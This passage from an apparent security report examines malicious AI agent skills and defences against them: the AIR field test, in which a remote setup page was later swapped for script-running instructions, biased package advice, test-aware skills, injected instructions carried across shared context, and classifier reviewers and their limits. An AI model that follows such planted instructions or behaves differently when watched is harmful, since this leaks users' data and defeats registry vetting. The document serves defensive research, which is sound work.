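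If a cautious model refuses a malicious instruction during the test, the test can't record the harm that instruction would have caused. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to carry out every instruction it reads. Such an agent would probably expose more attacks, but it might also raise more false alarms by following optional steps that a normal agent would skip. A simpler measure is to record every refusal and send the refused instruction to a reviewer.

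Results also vary between runs. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, reading and running them as before, the verdict matched the earlier one in 84% of cases. The disagreements mostly concerned skills that already looked suspicious, where a registry most needs a stable answer. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, so they could not measure this variation. Repeated runs with several models would help, though not against a skill that persuades every agent to stop when the agent appears to be in a test.

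### The cost of running every skill

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens for Cisco's scanner. Testing 100,000 skills one after another would take 177 days, but 20 machines could finish in nine. Guo and colleagues cite 500 new submissions a day for major platforms. Testing each one once would take about 21 hours, so one sandbox could just keep up, but five runs of each would need five sandboxes. Updates would add to this, and human review would probably cost more than the machines.

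*SkillsMetric* (2026) recommends saving money with tiers like SkillSieve's, but with a sandbox as the last tier. Its rules check more than 100 skills a second and leave roughly 2% for a language model. But if only flagged skills reached the sandbox, a well-disguised malicious skill would never run there. A registry can afford to run every new submission once, so it should do that and use scanner results to decide which ones to run again.

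### Biased advice

Some malicious skills do nothing that a system-call monitor would flag as harmful, such as stealing a file or contacting a suspicious server. When a skill steers a coding agent towards the attacker's software package, as in *Trust Me, Import This*, the test records only that the agent wrote the program the user asked for and that the program names the package. The package may not exist yet, because the attacker can register its name after the skill has passed.

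A registry could test whether a skill steers an agent toward an attacker's package by comparing the agent's answers to many ordinary programming tasks with and without the skill. The paper measures success as the average probability, across such tasks, that the attacker's package appears in the answer. A registry would not know which package to look for, so it would have to check for any package that became much more common when the skill was installed. Legitimate skills also produce this pattern, since a skill for a particular web framework should recommend libraries made for it. The registry can at least check whether each favoured package exists, how old it is and who publishes it.

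Advice in other fields is harder to test. A test run of the money-radar skill would have shown a routine request for a list of products and an answer recommending some of them. Only someone who knew that the publisher earned a commission from the links could have recognised the problem.

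## Publisher identity, updates and withdrawal

Even a perfect test covers a skill only as it was when tested. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a field test of what can happen afterwards. It had written a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and then built them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill's files contained nothing harmful, but they sent the agent to an outside web page for setup instructions, and AIR controlled that page.

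### The AIR field test

According to The Hacker News, AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars. The skill was accepted after a few days, so it appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

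According to AIR, scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh all passed the skill. They read only the submitted files, so they did not check the page. The claim is believable because three weeks earlier another security company, Trail of Bits, had got its own test skills past Cisco's scanner, ClawHub's detector and all three scanners on skills.sh.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) compared AIR's account with the traces on GitHub. He found no malicious line in the file. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details, which is reasonable advice for new software. The only fault was the linked address, which contained Stitch's name but did not belong to Google.

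| AIR's claim | Independent evidence |
| - | - |
| A popular collection accepted the skill | The public repository contains it |
| The submitted file contained nothing malicious | Hoppe read the file and agrees |
| The setup link led to AIR's own domain | The file links to a domain outside Google |
| Many people installed the skill | Public installation counters |
| The skill reached 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | No confirmation |

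The last claim is hard to reconcile with the installation counters. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed about 27,500 installations in July, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 30,624 later that month. AIR reportedly counted agents by the email addresses its script sent back. If all 26,000 agents came from the 27,500 installations, about 95% of installations led an agent to open the page and run the script, which seems far too high because many people install a skill and never use it.

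Some agents may have received the skill in ways that skills.sh does not count, because the collection also works as a set of Claude Code plugins. AIR's figure may also be closer to a count of installations than of agents that ran the script. AIR has a commercial interest in the test, since it used its account of it to promote a managed skill marketplace. CTech reports that AIR's founders started the company in February 2026 and raised $50 million. None of this affects the main finding, which would hold even if the skill had reached only 26 agents.

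### Four mechanisms from package registries

Package registries have several ways to show that a release is what it claims to be. Each would help with some attacks on skills.

To pin a skill, an installer can compute a cryptographic hash of every file, list the file paths with their hashes in a fixed order, and then hash the list. Changing a single character in any file changes the final hash, so the installer can refuse the altered folder. npm's lock files do much the same for package archives. Anyone who had pinned a Paperclip skill before the attacker altered it would have kept the clean version. Pinning does not help people who first install a skill after the change, and it delays security fixes until someone approves a new version.

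A signature ties a release to whoever holds a particular key. The publisher signs the release's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. npm signs packages with the registry's own key, which proves that an archive came from npm but not who wrote it. If authors signed their own releases, an attacker who took over an author's registry account, but not the signing key, could not publish an update that existing users' agents would accept. New users would get less protection, because anyone can create a key, and a lookalike publisher's signature on his own skill would be valid.

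Provenance records identify the source a release came from. npm and PyPI accept signed statements from build services such as GitHub Actions that name the repository and commit behind a package. Packages need this because the archive a developer downloads can differ from the public source code. Most skills have no build step, so a registry could compare the uploaded folder directly with the named commit. This would expose an upload that falsely claimed to come from a company's repository, but not one from an attacker who had stolen a developer's access to the real repository.

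When a GitHub user renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository under it. Security Affairs reports that GitHub blocks this if the repository had more than 100 clones at the time of the renaming, but that researchers found a flaw in that protection. Small skill repositories could easily fall below the threshold. The seven repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues found open to takeover show that this risk applies to skills. A provenance record should therefore include GitHub's permanent account and repository numbers, which a new owner of the name cannot copy.

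The fourth mechanism is an append-only public log of the name, version and hash of every release. Such logs usually arrange the entries in a tree of hashes, with a single hash at the top that depends on all of them. An agent can then check that a release is in the log without downloading all of it. For a log of one million releases, it needs about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000).

A log would let authors watch for releases they did not make. If agents rejected unlogged releases, an attacker who broke into a registry could not secretly give one victim a different version. A log would also have cleared up much of the confusion over the ClawHavoc counts.

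None of the four measures would have stopped AIR. The skill's hash never changed, AIR was the real author, the files came from the stated repository, and a log would have listed them correctly.

### A pinned skill whose behaviour changes

Suppose monthly-expense-report's author replaces the file of foreign travel rules with a link to a web page, because daily allowances change often. On 1 September the office manager's company reviews the skill and the page, approves both and pins the folder to its hash. On 1 October the page's owner adds an instruction for the agent to send every finished report to an outside address.

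The manager's agent checks the hash in October, and it matches. The agent loads the skill, opens the page because someone travelled abroad, and may now send her report to a stranger. Every check has worked as designed. In symbols, the agent's behaviour at time *t* is

behaviour = *f*(*S*, *P*ₜ, *M*)

where *S* is the skill's folder, *P*ₜ is whatever text the agent fetches at that time, and *M* is the model with its surrounding software. The hash depends on *S* alone. The review covered *S* and the page as it stood on 1 September.

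The re-review on skills.sh has the same gap, because a new page behind an old link leaves the folder's hash unchanged.

#### Bundling, forbidding or reviewing again

The simplest remedy is to bundle the text by saving the allowances as a file in the folder. The registry can then review each change as a new version with a new hash. Bundling works well for rules, manuals and setup guides but poorly for exchange rates, which would be out of date within a day.

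A registry could instead forbid remote instructions while allowing remote data. This is a sensible rule for authors, but a registry can enforce it only in part, because someone could later add an instruction to a remote table of exchange rates, and the model would receive both as the same kind of text. A registry could enforce a ban on all fetching, but that would remove many useful skills.

Rules about installing software are easier to apply. The software company JFrog sells a scanner for companies' own skill collections. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill that has the agent install an unverified skill from GitHub. The scanner labels this suspicious because it could be an attack or legitimate, and each company can set a policy for handling such skills. A public registry could hold back any skill that installs software by following instructions on an outside page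 until the author names the exact package and version.

The remaining option is to review the skill again when a linked page changes. A registry would store a hash of each page, then fetch the page regularly and compare. With daily checks, a hostile page could go unnoticed for up to a day, exposing everyone who used an installed copy during that time. Pages with advertisements or dates would also set off constant false alarms. The most serious weakness is that a web server can send one page to the registry and another to users' agents.

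An agent can close that last gap by checking the page. The skill would list each outside page with its approved hash, and the agent would refuse any text that did not match. Browsers already do this for scripts that a website loads from elsewhere. This check gives much the same protection as bundling, with the same inconvenience, because the skill stops working whenever the page changes. The rule also has to cover any further pages that an approved page links to.

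The expense skill should probably keep the travel rules in its folder and use a small script to fetch the exchange rates and pass on only numbers. A hostile page could still do harm by falsifying a rate, but it could not give the agent instructions.

### Names and badges

Users who cannot inspect a skill often rely on its publisher's name. On ClawHub, the names of plugins, which are code extensions for OpenClaw, can begin with a prefix called a scope, such as @openclaw/. In June 2026 the security company Manifold found that 23 plugins under the scopes @openclaw and @clawhub belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that ClawHub listed 1,508 plugins, 557 of them with a scope. ClawHub's documentation required the scope to match the owner, but ClawHub did not enforce this consistently.

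Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Perhaps some authors used the scope to mean "made for OpenClaw". The plugins were still risky because several could make payments, run commands on the user's computer or export an agent's configuration. Users might more readily grant such powers to a plugin they thought was official. According to HEAL Security, Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June. By 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and added a procedure for disputing a name.

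Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* (2026) reports that ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published. A registry that introduces a naming rule should therefore apply it to existing packages as well as new ones.

Reserved scopes help only if people install by the full name. ClawHub's *RADAAR* page, for a social media plugin, shows an official installation command with the scoped name @radaario/openclaw-plugin, which matches the owner's account. The author's text further down the page gives a command with the short name radaar. If someone else controlled the short name, a user who copied that command could install the wrong plugin. A registry could easily flag pages where the author's command and the official one use different package names.

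Skills have weaker protection than plugins. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that skill names have no namespaces and that anyone can call a skill "official" or "verified". A trustworthy badge has to come from the registry and appear in a part of the page that skill authors cannot edit. The badge protects people better than agents, because an agent reads the author's description and may believe a false claim in it. The program around the model should check the publisher before loading the description.

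Even a genuine badge may prove little about who runs an account. In February 2026 ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Attackers can meet this requirement by registering accounts in advance. A "confirmed GitHub account" badge would have been accurate for both an established developer and an attacker in the FakeGit campaign whose account name differed from the developer's by one character. Island found that the attacker's profile closely copied the developer's.

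Quality scores can mislead in another way. Tessl, a service that rates skills, gave brand-landingpage 16 out of 16 for structure and formatting. Skillstore labelled the skill "Low Risk" on its *brand-landingpage* page, but also listed its use of external commands and the network. Both ratings may have been accurate about the files, but a user could have taken either as evidence that the setup link was safe.

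### Stars and download counts

GitHub stars belong to a repository, so brand-landingpage inherited stars that people had given the collection when it did not include that skill. A registry that shows stars next to a single skill should at least show how many other skills share them. Small counts can also mislead. Island describes a fake skill collection with 63 stars and 18 forks, enough to look established at a glance.

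Download counts have the advantage that a registry can control how it collects them. However, Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports a flaw in ClawHub's download counting that let any attacker move a skill to first place in the rankings. According to the summary in Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*, the system that counted downloads required no login and did not limit repeated requests. OpenClaw's team fixed the flaw within 24 hours. The fix makes the counts harder to inflate, but an attacker can still pay for installations or automate them from many addresses.

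An accurate download count shows only how many people downloaded a skill. It doesn't show whether they checked it, and the version they downloaded may differ from the current one. Counts would be more useful if registries gave them for each version, so that downloads of older versions did not count toward a new release.

### Updates

Automatic updates deliver hostile changes as quickly as security fixes. A common compromise for packages is to wait a few days before installing a new release, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. This works only where people are examining new releases. A one-day delay would have been enough to avoid the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages, but not his altered skills, which took weeks to come to light.

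A registry therefore needs its own rules for when to review a skill again. It should do so when the files change, when a new outside address appears in the text, or when a new scanner version flags something the old one missed. A change of owner also deserves a review, even if the files stay the same, because the next update will come from someone else. Reviewers can save time by reading only what changed in an update, provided they also check how the change affects the rest of the skill. For example, a new line can make the agent run an existing file just by mentioning it.

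### Withdrawing an installed skill

Delisting a skill prevents new users from finding it through the registry, but installed copies keep working. Forks also keep working, as the TrojanPony campaign showed.

The brand-landingpage skill stayed available after AIR made its risks public in a report on 22 June. Users could still install it in late July, and Hoppe found the file on GitHub on 23 September. The text also spread, with skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* appearing under a second account and Implexa's *brand-landingpage* showing a near-identical skill. The maintainers may have seen no reason to remove a harmless demonstration, but copies with the original link depend on who owns the domain. If AIR let its registration lapse, a stranger could buy the domain and write new instructions for all of those copies.

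#### Notices

A notice has to reach the people who have a copy of the skill. skills.sh cannot email them, because it receives installation reports anonymously. airano's post *Malware Found in AI Agent Skills* reported five malicious skills with about 1,016 downloads in total and explained what affected users should do, but users who never read it would not know to check. The agent program could warn users more reliably by comparing its installed skills with a list of known problems each time it starts. To cover skills that a tool runs for one session without installing, the program would also have to record their hashes.

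Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not undo all of the skill's changes. Oathe, a company that audits skills, cites a VirusTotal finding that malicious skills write instructions into SOUL.md, a file that OpenClaw agents read as standing guidance. Those instructions remain after the user removes the skill. A useful withdrawal notice would name every file the skill is known to change and every kind of key the user should replace. A registry that kept records of its execution tests would already have part of that list.

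#### Remote disabling and revocation lists

Google can disable a malicious Chrome extension on users' computers, and a skill registry could arrange something similar with agent developers. This would stop a malicious skill faster than any notice could. But a false alarm or a stolen administrator's account could also disable legitimate skills on thousands of machines at once. Remote disabling makes sense for confirmed malware, with an explanation on the user's screen and a way to appeal, but a warning is better for a skill that is only suspected of being malicious.

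A revocation list relies on agents to enforce it. The registry signs a list of hashes of malicious skills, and agents download it regularly and refuse to load any skill on it. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a list of 2,000 malicious skills, the rough estimate for the two registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, would take only 64 kilobytes. Because each agent downloads the whole list, the registry does not learn which skills a user has.

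Hashes identify exact copies of a skill, including unchanged forks, but adding a single space changes the hash. The revocation list should therefore also include the accounts of confirmed attackers and the addresses their skills contact. If AIR's test had been a real attack, one entry for the domain would have covered every copy that kept the link, under any name. The agent's maker also has to decide what the agent does when it cannot download the list, because an attacker could block the download to keep a revoked skill running. The agent could accept a list up to a day old and after that warn the user before loading third-party skills.

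### What the format and the registries provide

The table shows the position in autumn 2026. Public information leaves several points open, and the table marks these as unclear.

| Mechanism | Agent Skills specification | ClawHub | skills.sh |
| - | - | - | - |
| Fixed versions | Optional free-form version number | Numbered versions and a lock file | Basic install command names a repository without a version |
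| Publisher identity | No verified publisher field | Account name and a section for official listings | GitHub account name and a section for official skills |
| Author's signature | No field | Unclear | Unclear |
| Provenance and public release log | No requirement | Unclear | Unclear |
| Review after a file changes | Outside its scope | Automated checks on releases | New review when the folder's hash changes |
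| Withdrawal | No mechanism | Can hide a skill and stop new installations | Can drop a skill from rankings and search |
| Disabling installed copies | No mechanism | Unclear | Unclear |

ClawHub could add protections more easily than skills.sh because it stores the files and could attach a signature or log entry to each release. skills.sh would have to work through its installer. The install command in skills.sh's *The Agent Skills Directory* names only an owner and a repository. The installer could record the exact commit and folder hash on the first installation and ask the user before accepting a change to either.

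Registries and agent platforms need a shared way to handle withdrawn skills, because many platforms load the same skill format and a user may have skills from several sources in one folder. If each registry published revocations in its own way, most agents would probably read none of them. The maintainers of the standard could define one format for revocation lists and one way to record where an installed skill came from, while each registry decides what to revoke.

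## Permissions and isolation for installed skills

Every method of vetting lets some malicious skills through, so the damage also depends on what an installed skill can reach. In March 2026 the security company CertiK published a demonstration in which a skill it had written ran a command on a computer hosting OpenClaw. CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that agent developers should worry less about detecting malicious skills and more about containing them.

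### The CertiK demonstration

CertiK's skill, test-web-searcher, searched the web and passed the results to a formatting module. The skill took part of the module's location from a remote server's reply. The code seemed to accept only local modules, but a full web address in the reply overrode that restriction, so whoever ran the server could make the skill load code of their choice. A fixed list of permitted modules would have removed the flaw. CertiK expected reviewers to find the flaw plausible because a careless developer could have made the same mistake.

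ClawHub's own review rated the skill suspicious. VirusTotal's scan was still pending. Scans could stay pending for hours or days, and ClawHub let people install skills in the meantime. CertiK installed the skill without any meaningful warning. It then asked OpenClaw over Telegram to use the skill, and the server's code opened the calculator on the host computer. An attacker could have run a more harmful program in the same way.

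The demonstration is weaker evidence against detection than CertiK suggests. ClawHub's review noticed a problem, but the registry did not act on it. Holding each new skill until all its scans finish would fix this. Tests by Saha and colleagues better support CertiK's broader premise, since many reworded malicious skills avoided a blocking verdict. CertiK also offers its own skill scanner, so its argument is partly against its commercial interest.

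CertiK compares skills to phone apps. Apple reviews apps before listing them, but the phone's operating system also sandboxes every approved app. CertiK wants agents to sandbox third-party skills by default, require each skill to declare the resources it needs, and block access to anything else while the skill runs. Until agents do this, CertiK advises people to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive files and credentials.

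### Files, network, processes and credentials

A sandbox replaces a program's ambient authority with a short list of things it may reach. The operating system checks each request against the list, regardless of why the program made it. File isolation limits which folders a program can read or change. Process isolation keeps it from interfering with other programs and applies the same limits to any program it starts.

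Sandboxed commands in Anthropic's Claude Code have no direct route to the internet. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network space whose only exit is a proxy, a relay program on the user's computer. The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list of approved hosts.

File and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a program with network access can send out any SSH keys it can read, while one that can change any file can escape the sandbox and gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the agent's own settings and skill folders, even inside a folder the user has made writable. This also stops a malicious script in the sandbox from rewriting the user's other skills.

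Approving a host can allow more than the user intended. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host's name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If a user allows GitHub, the proxy cannot distinguish an upload to the user's repository from one to an attacker's.

Some skills need a password or key to do their job. Stealing these credentials is less useful if they expire quickly. For example, a token that opens one storage folder for 15 minutes is useless to a thief the next day, though a malicious skill can still misuse it immediately. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter arrangement for the cloud version of Codex, which makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts work.

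Claude Code can instead mask a credential. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only into requests to approved hosts, so a script can use the credential without being able to copy it. Users have to list every credential they want to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list. Masking doesn't prevent misuse of the service itself, so a script with a masked GitHub token could still delete a repository if the token allows it.

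### What three agents enforce by default

The table compares Claude Code in October 2026, Codex in June 2026 and OpenClaw in March 2026. The OpenClaw column relies on CertiK's account of OpenClaw's documentation, and the defaults may have changed since.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | OpenClaw |
| - | - | - | - |
| Sandbox by default | Off | On | Optional, using Docker |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands the model generates | Depends on several separate settings |
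| Changing files | With the sandbox on, the working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, which includes temporary folders | Depends on deployment |
| Network | With the sandbox on, each new host needs approval | Off for commands | Depends on deployment |
| Usual approver | A classifier model | The user | Separate setting for running commands on the host |

By default, Claude Code relies mainly on a model's judgement, while Codex relies mainly on a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode. Recent versions start terminal sessions in this mode.

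Claude Code's optional sandbox restricts only shell commands. It doesn't cover the agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages, or MCP servers that run on the user's computer. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the agent can still open the folder with its file tool unless a separate permission rule prevents it. To put everything inside a single boundary, the user has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

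For convenience, Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude can ask to rerun the command outside, and the rerun needs no new approval if the user has already approved all commands of that type. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. A user or company can switch off both behaviours.

Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, but Codex does. This gap affects Windows users of Claude Code skills, whom the TrojanPony attacker has already targeted.

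### The tool list in SKILL.md

Agent Skills defines the optional allowed-tools field only as a list of pre-approved tools, so it falls short of the kind of permission declaration CertiK wants. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code can still use every other tool under the user's normal settings. To block a tool, the user has to write a deny rule.

Developers can easily misread the field. Correctless' *Disallowed-Tools Frontmatter*, documentation for an open-source project, for example, describes it as a whitelist that makes all unlisted tools unavailable. The same page reports that Claude Code has added a disallowed-tools field, which removes tools while a skill is active. An honest author can use this field to limit the damage if a document contains prompt injection, but an attacker would leave it out.

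Two other Claude Code features deserve more suspicion than the tool list. A line in SKILL.md can run a shell command before the model receives the skill, and the command's output replaces the line. A skill can also define hooks, which are programs that Claude Code starts at set points. Command hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Claude Code runs these commands itself, so a model's refusal to follow malicious text gives no protection. A setting in Claude Code disables the inline commands, and registries should review both features as code.

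A declaration that did restrict a skill would list the folders, hosts, tools and credentials it needs. The agent would then grant only the overlap between that list and the user's or company's policy:

granted = declared ∩ allowed

An attacker can declare that a skill needs every permission, but it is easier for a reviewer to question why an expense-report skill needs access to email than to find one harmful sentence in its instructions. Declarations also help with updates, since a registry can hold any new version that needs more permissions than the old one.

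### An expense report with one folder and no network

Suppose monthly-expense-report includes the travel rules, and the finance department saves a file of exchange rates with the receipts each month. The skill then needs no network access. The office manager's agent can read the skill's files, read and change one folder called Expenses, and reach nothing else on her computer. These limits cover the agent's own tools as well as the script. The agent program still has to contact the company that runs the model, so the text of the receipts leaves the computer.

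| Attack | Outcome |
| - | - |
| The script or the agent reads SSH keys in another folder | The file limit stops it |
| The script uploads the receipts | The network limit stops it |
| The skill downloads malware | The network limit stops it |
| Malware in the skill's folder sets itself to run at every startup | The file limit stops it |
| The skill deletes or encrypts the receipts | Still possible |
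| The skill falsifies the figures | Still possible |
| The agent's answer contains a link that leaks data when clicked | Still possible |
| The skill persuades the manager to install a program herself | Still possible |

The manager can avoid losing her receipts by giving the agent read-only access to them and having it write the report to a separate folder.

Falsified figures are harder to prevent because writing figures is the skill's job. Suppose three receipts are for €84, €126 and €40, which add up to €250. If the skill reports a total of €290, a separate program that adds up the entries will find the error. If the skill has the agent enter the first receipt as €124, the entries add up to €290, so someone has to compare them with the receipts to find the error. The skill could also change the bank account for the reimbursement. Many companies require a second person to approve payments,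 and that person can catch both kinds of fraud, provided they check the original documents, not only the agent's report.

Codex comes close to these limits with little setup. If the manager starts it in the Expenses folder, its commands can change only the workspace and have no network access, although Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control. She would also have to turn off web search and block reading outside the folder. Users can make chosen files unreadable, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles in which she could save all these settings.

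Claude Code needs more changes. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. The manager would have to turn on the sandbox, block reading outside the working folder, refuse all network hosts, prevent commands that fail in the sandbox from being retried outside it, and add rules for the file and web tools. In both products, these settings apply to a session or a project, so they would also restrict any other skill she used there.

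### Instructions in a shared context

A script can run in its own process under limits that end with that process, but the instructions in SKILL.md enter the same context as everything else the agent reads. According to Anthropic, a skill's text stays in a Claude Code conversation for the rest of the session. When the conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary but adds back the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total.

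Suppose the expense skill contains an instruction, presented as good bookkeeping, to include the latest expense figures in all later emails to suppliers. The skill has no network access. An hour later the manager asks the agent to answer a supplier, and the agent loads a mail skill that is allowed to read and send email. The instruction and the figures are still in the context. If the agent follows the instruction, every action falls within the mail skill's permissions, and the sandbox around the expense script has nothing to block.

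When the expense skill and the mail skill share a context, an instruction from either one can use either skill's permissions. Restricting the agent to the permissions the two skills have in common would leave it able to do almost nothing, because the expense skill cannot send email and the mail skill cannot access the Expenses folder. Switching to the permissions of whichever skill is active would not prevent the leak, because the mail skill is active when it occurs.

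A description can have a similar effect without anyone using the skill, because it is normally in context from the start.

#### A separate agent for each skill

The agent program can run each third-party skill in a second agent with its own context, tools and sandbox. The main agent sends the second agent a task and receives the result. Claude Code partly supports this through a field in SKILL.md that makes a skill run in a subagent, a helper agent with a separate context. But the skill's author sets the field and a hostile author would omit it, so the agent program would have to impose the separation itself.

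The second agent's output also needs limits, because an agent that can return any text can return an instruction to the main agent. For the expense report, a program could accept only a total, a list of amounts and a file name.

Running skills in separate agents uses more tokens and is less convenient. A separate agent can't see the conversation unless the main agent passes it on. Passing a 20,000-token conversation to four separate agents means processing 80,000 more tokens, and it gives each skill material it may not need. Isolation also doesn't suit some skills, such as guides to a company's writing style or coding conventions, which have to influence the main agent directly. Anthropic's documentation describes such reference skills as running alongside the conversation.

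#### Tracking untrusted text

Another approach is to label each piece of text with its source and carry the labels through the session. The difficulty is the model, which bases every token on all the text before it. A cautious tracker therefore has to give any output the labels of everything the model has read:

*L*(output) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the texts in the context and *L* is the set of labels on each. Once the agent has loaded a stranger's SKILL.md, everything it produces carries the stranger's label. A rule against all labelled actions would stop the skill from doing its job.

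It would be more practical for the agent program to ask for approval only when an action carries a stranger's label and would send private data to an outside address. In the example, the program would ask the manager before sending her expenses to the supplier. False alarms would become more frequent during a session, because labels accumulate until she starts a new one. After one third-party skill and one private document, the program would have to ask about nearly every outgoing message.

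Tracking exact strings is more precise, and it works in vetting, where SkillDetonate can plant numbered markers in place of secrets. It works less well for real expense figures, because an agent can round them or describe them in words, and a search for the original numbers would then miss them.

#### Checking every action

The agent program can also check each proposed action against a policy before carrying it out. The policy can use fixed rules, which are predictable, such as one that forbids emailing attachments from the Expenses folder to addresses outside the company. But someone has to write such rules in advance, and this one would not stop an email with the same figures in its body.

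A second model can judge cases that no rule covers. OpenAI's Codex has an optional reviewer agent that checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. The agent reviews only actions that already need approval, so it would not examine a falsified figure written inside the permitted folder.

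Claude Code's classifier can also review network access one command at a time. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent names the hosts a command needs, and an approval lasts only as long as that command, so a malicious skill loaded later cannot use it. In Manual mode, a user who allows a host opens it for the rest of the session, or for future sessions too if she chooses not to be asked again. This approval applies to the whole session or project, so other skills can use it.

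These reviews need extra model calls and sometimes block legitimate work. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The reviewing model can also misjudge an action, especially if an attacker has made it look like ordinary business. For example, a checker that sees only the current action might have no reason to object to an email to a known supplier.

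### Measuring whether limits work

Li and colleagues' code-injection tests and the PowerPoint demonstration show that limits enforced outside the model can stop some attacks, but neither gave each skill its own permissions.

A test of per-skill permissions has to use the same agent, skills and tasks with and without the limits. It should report how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, and how much time and model use the limits add. The attack rate alone is misleading, since a system that refuses every tool call would have a perfect score. The test should also include attacks that plant an instruction in one skill and carry it out with another skill's permissions. It should cover attacks that stay within a skill's own permissions too, such as falsifying figures.

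The number of people who keep the limits on matters as much as their strength. Take an invented case in which attacks succeed 40% of the time without limits. A strict system reduces this to 4% but breaks so many tasks that a third of users turn it off. Across all users, attacks then succeed in

(2/3 × 4%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 16%

of cases. A looser system that lets 10% of attacks through, but that only 5% of users turn off, comes to 11.5%. The looser system protects more people, although it would look worse in a laboratory.

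### Broad access and habitual approval

CertiK concedes that people will run skills unsandboxed if the sandbox is hard to use, interrupts them repeatedly or breaks common skills. Critics of strict permissions can also argue that useful skills need broad access. A deployment skill, for example, needs cloud credentials and network access, and a personal assistant can do little without access to email and files.

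Many tasks need only a few known resources. OpenAI does not give its own Codex agents open network access. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which OpenAI considers enough for common work. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and software developers may have a more predictable set of destinations than someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday. In Pandey and colleagues' test runs, far fewer skills ran shell commands than appeared able to, which also suggests that many tasks need only limited access. Short sessions miss some legitimate uses, so this gap probably exaggerates how much access a registry could remove.

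Users can grant permissions separately to a skill that needs broad access. A deployment skill, for example, could have a token for a single project and access to one cloud provider, but no permission to read the user's email. A compromised version could still damage that project, but not the user's other accounts.

One complaint about permission prompts is that people who see the same question all day stop reading it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but careful users would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. It would be more informative to know how many dangerous requests people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) claims that the classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. This result supports the complaint more directly, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

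A system can also ask people for approval less often, rather than replace them with a classifier. A sandbox makes this possible because the agent can run a command without approval if the command cannot reach anything important. TrueFoundry, a vendor writing about Claude Code, cites an internal Anthropic test in which sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The test counted prompts, not attacks, so it does not show whether people answered the remaining prompts more carefully.

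The wording of those questions probably matters too. The office manager can learn very little from a request to run Python, like the one in the PowerPoint demonstration. She has a better chance of making a sound decision if the question is "monthly-expense-report wants to send a file to an address it did not declare. Allow this once?" The agent program can produce that question only if it has a declaration to compare with the action and can identify which skill led to the action, which it often cannot do in a shared context.
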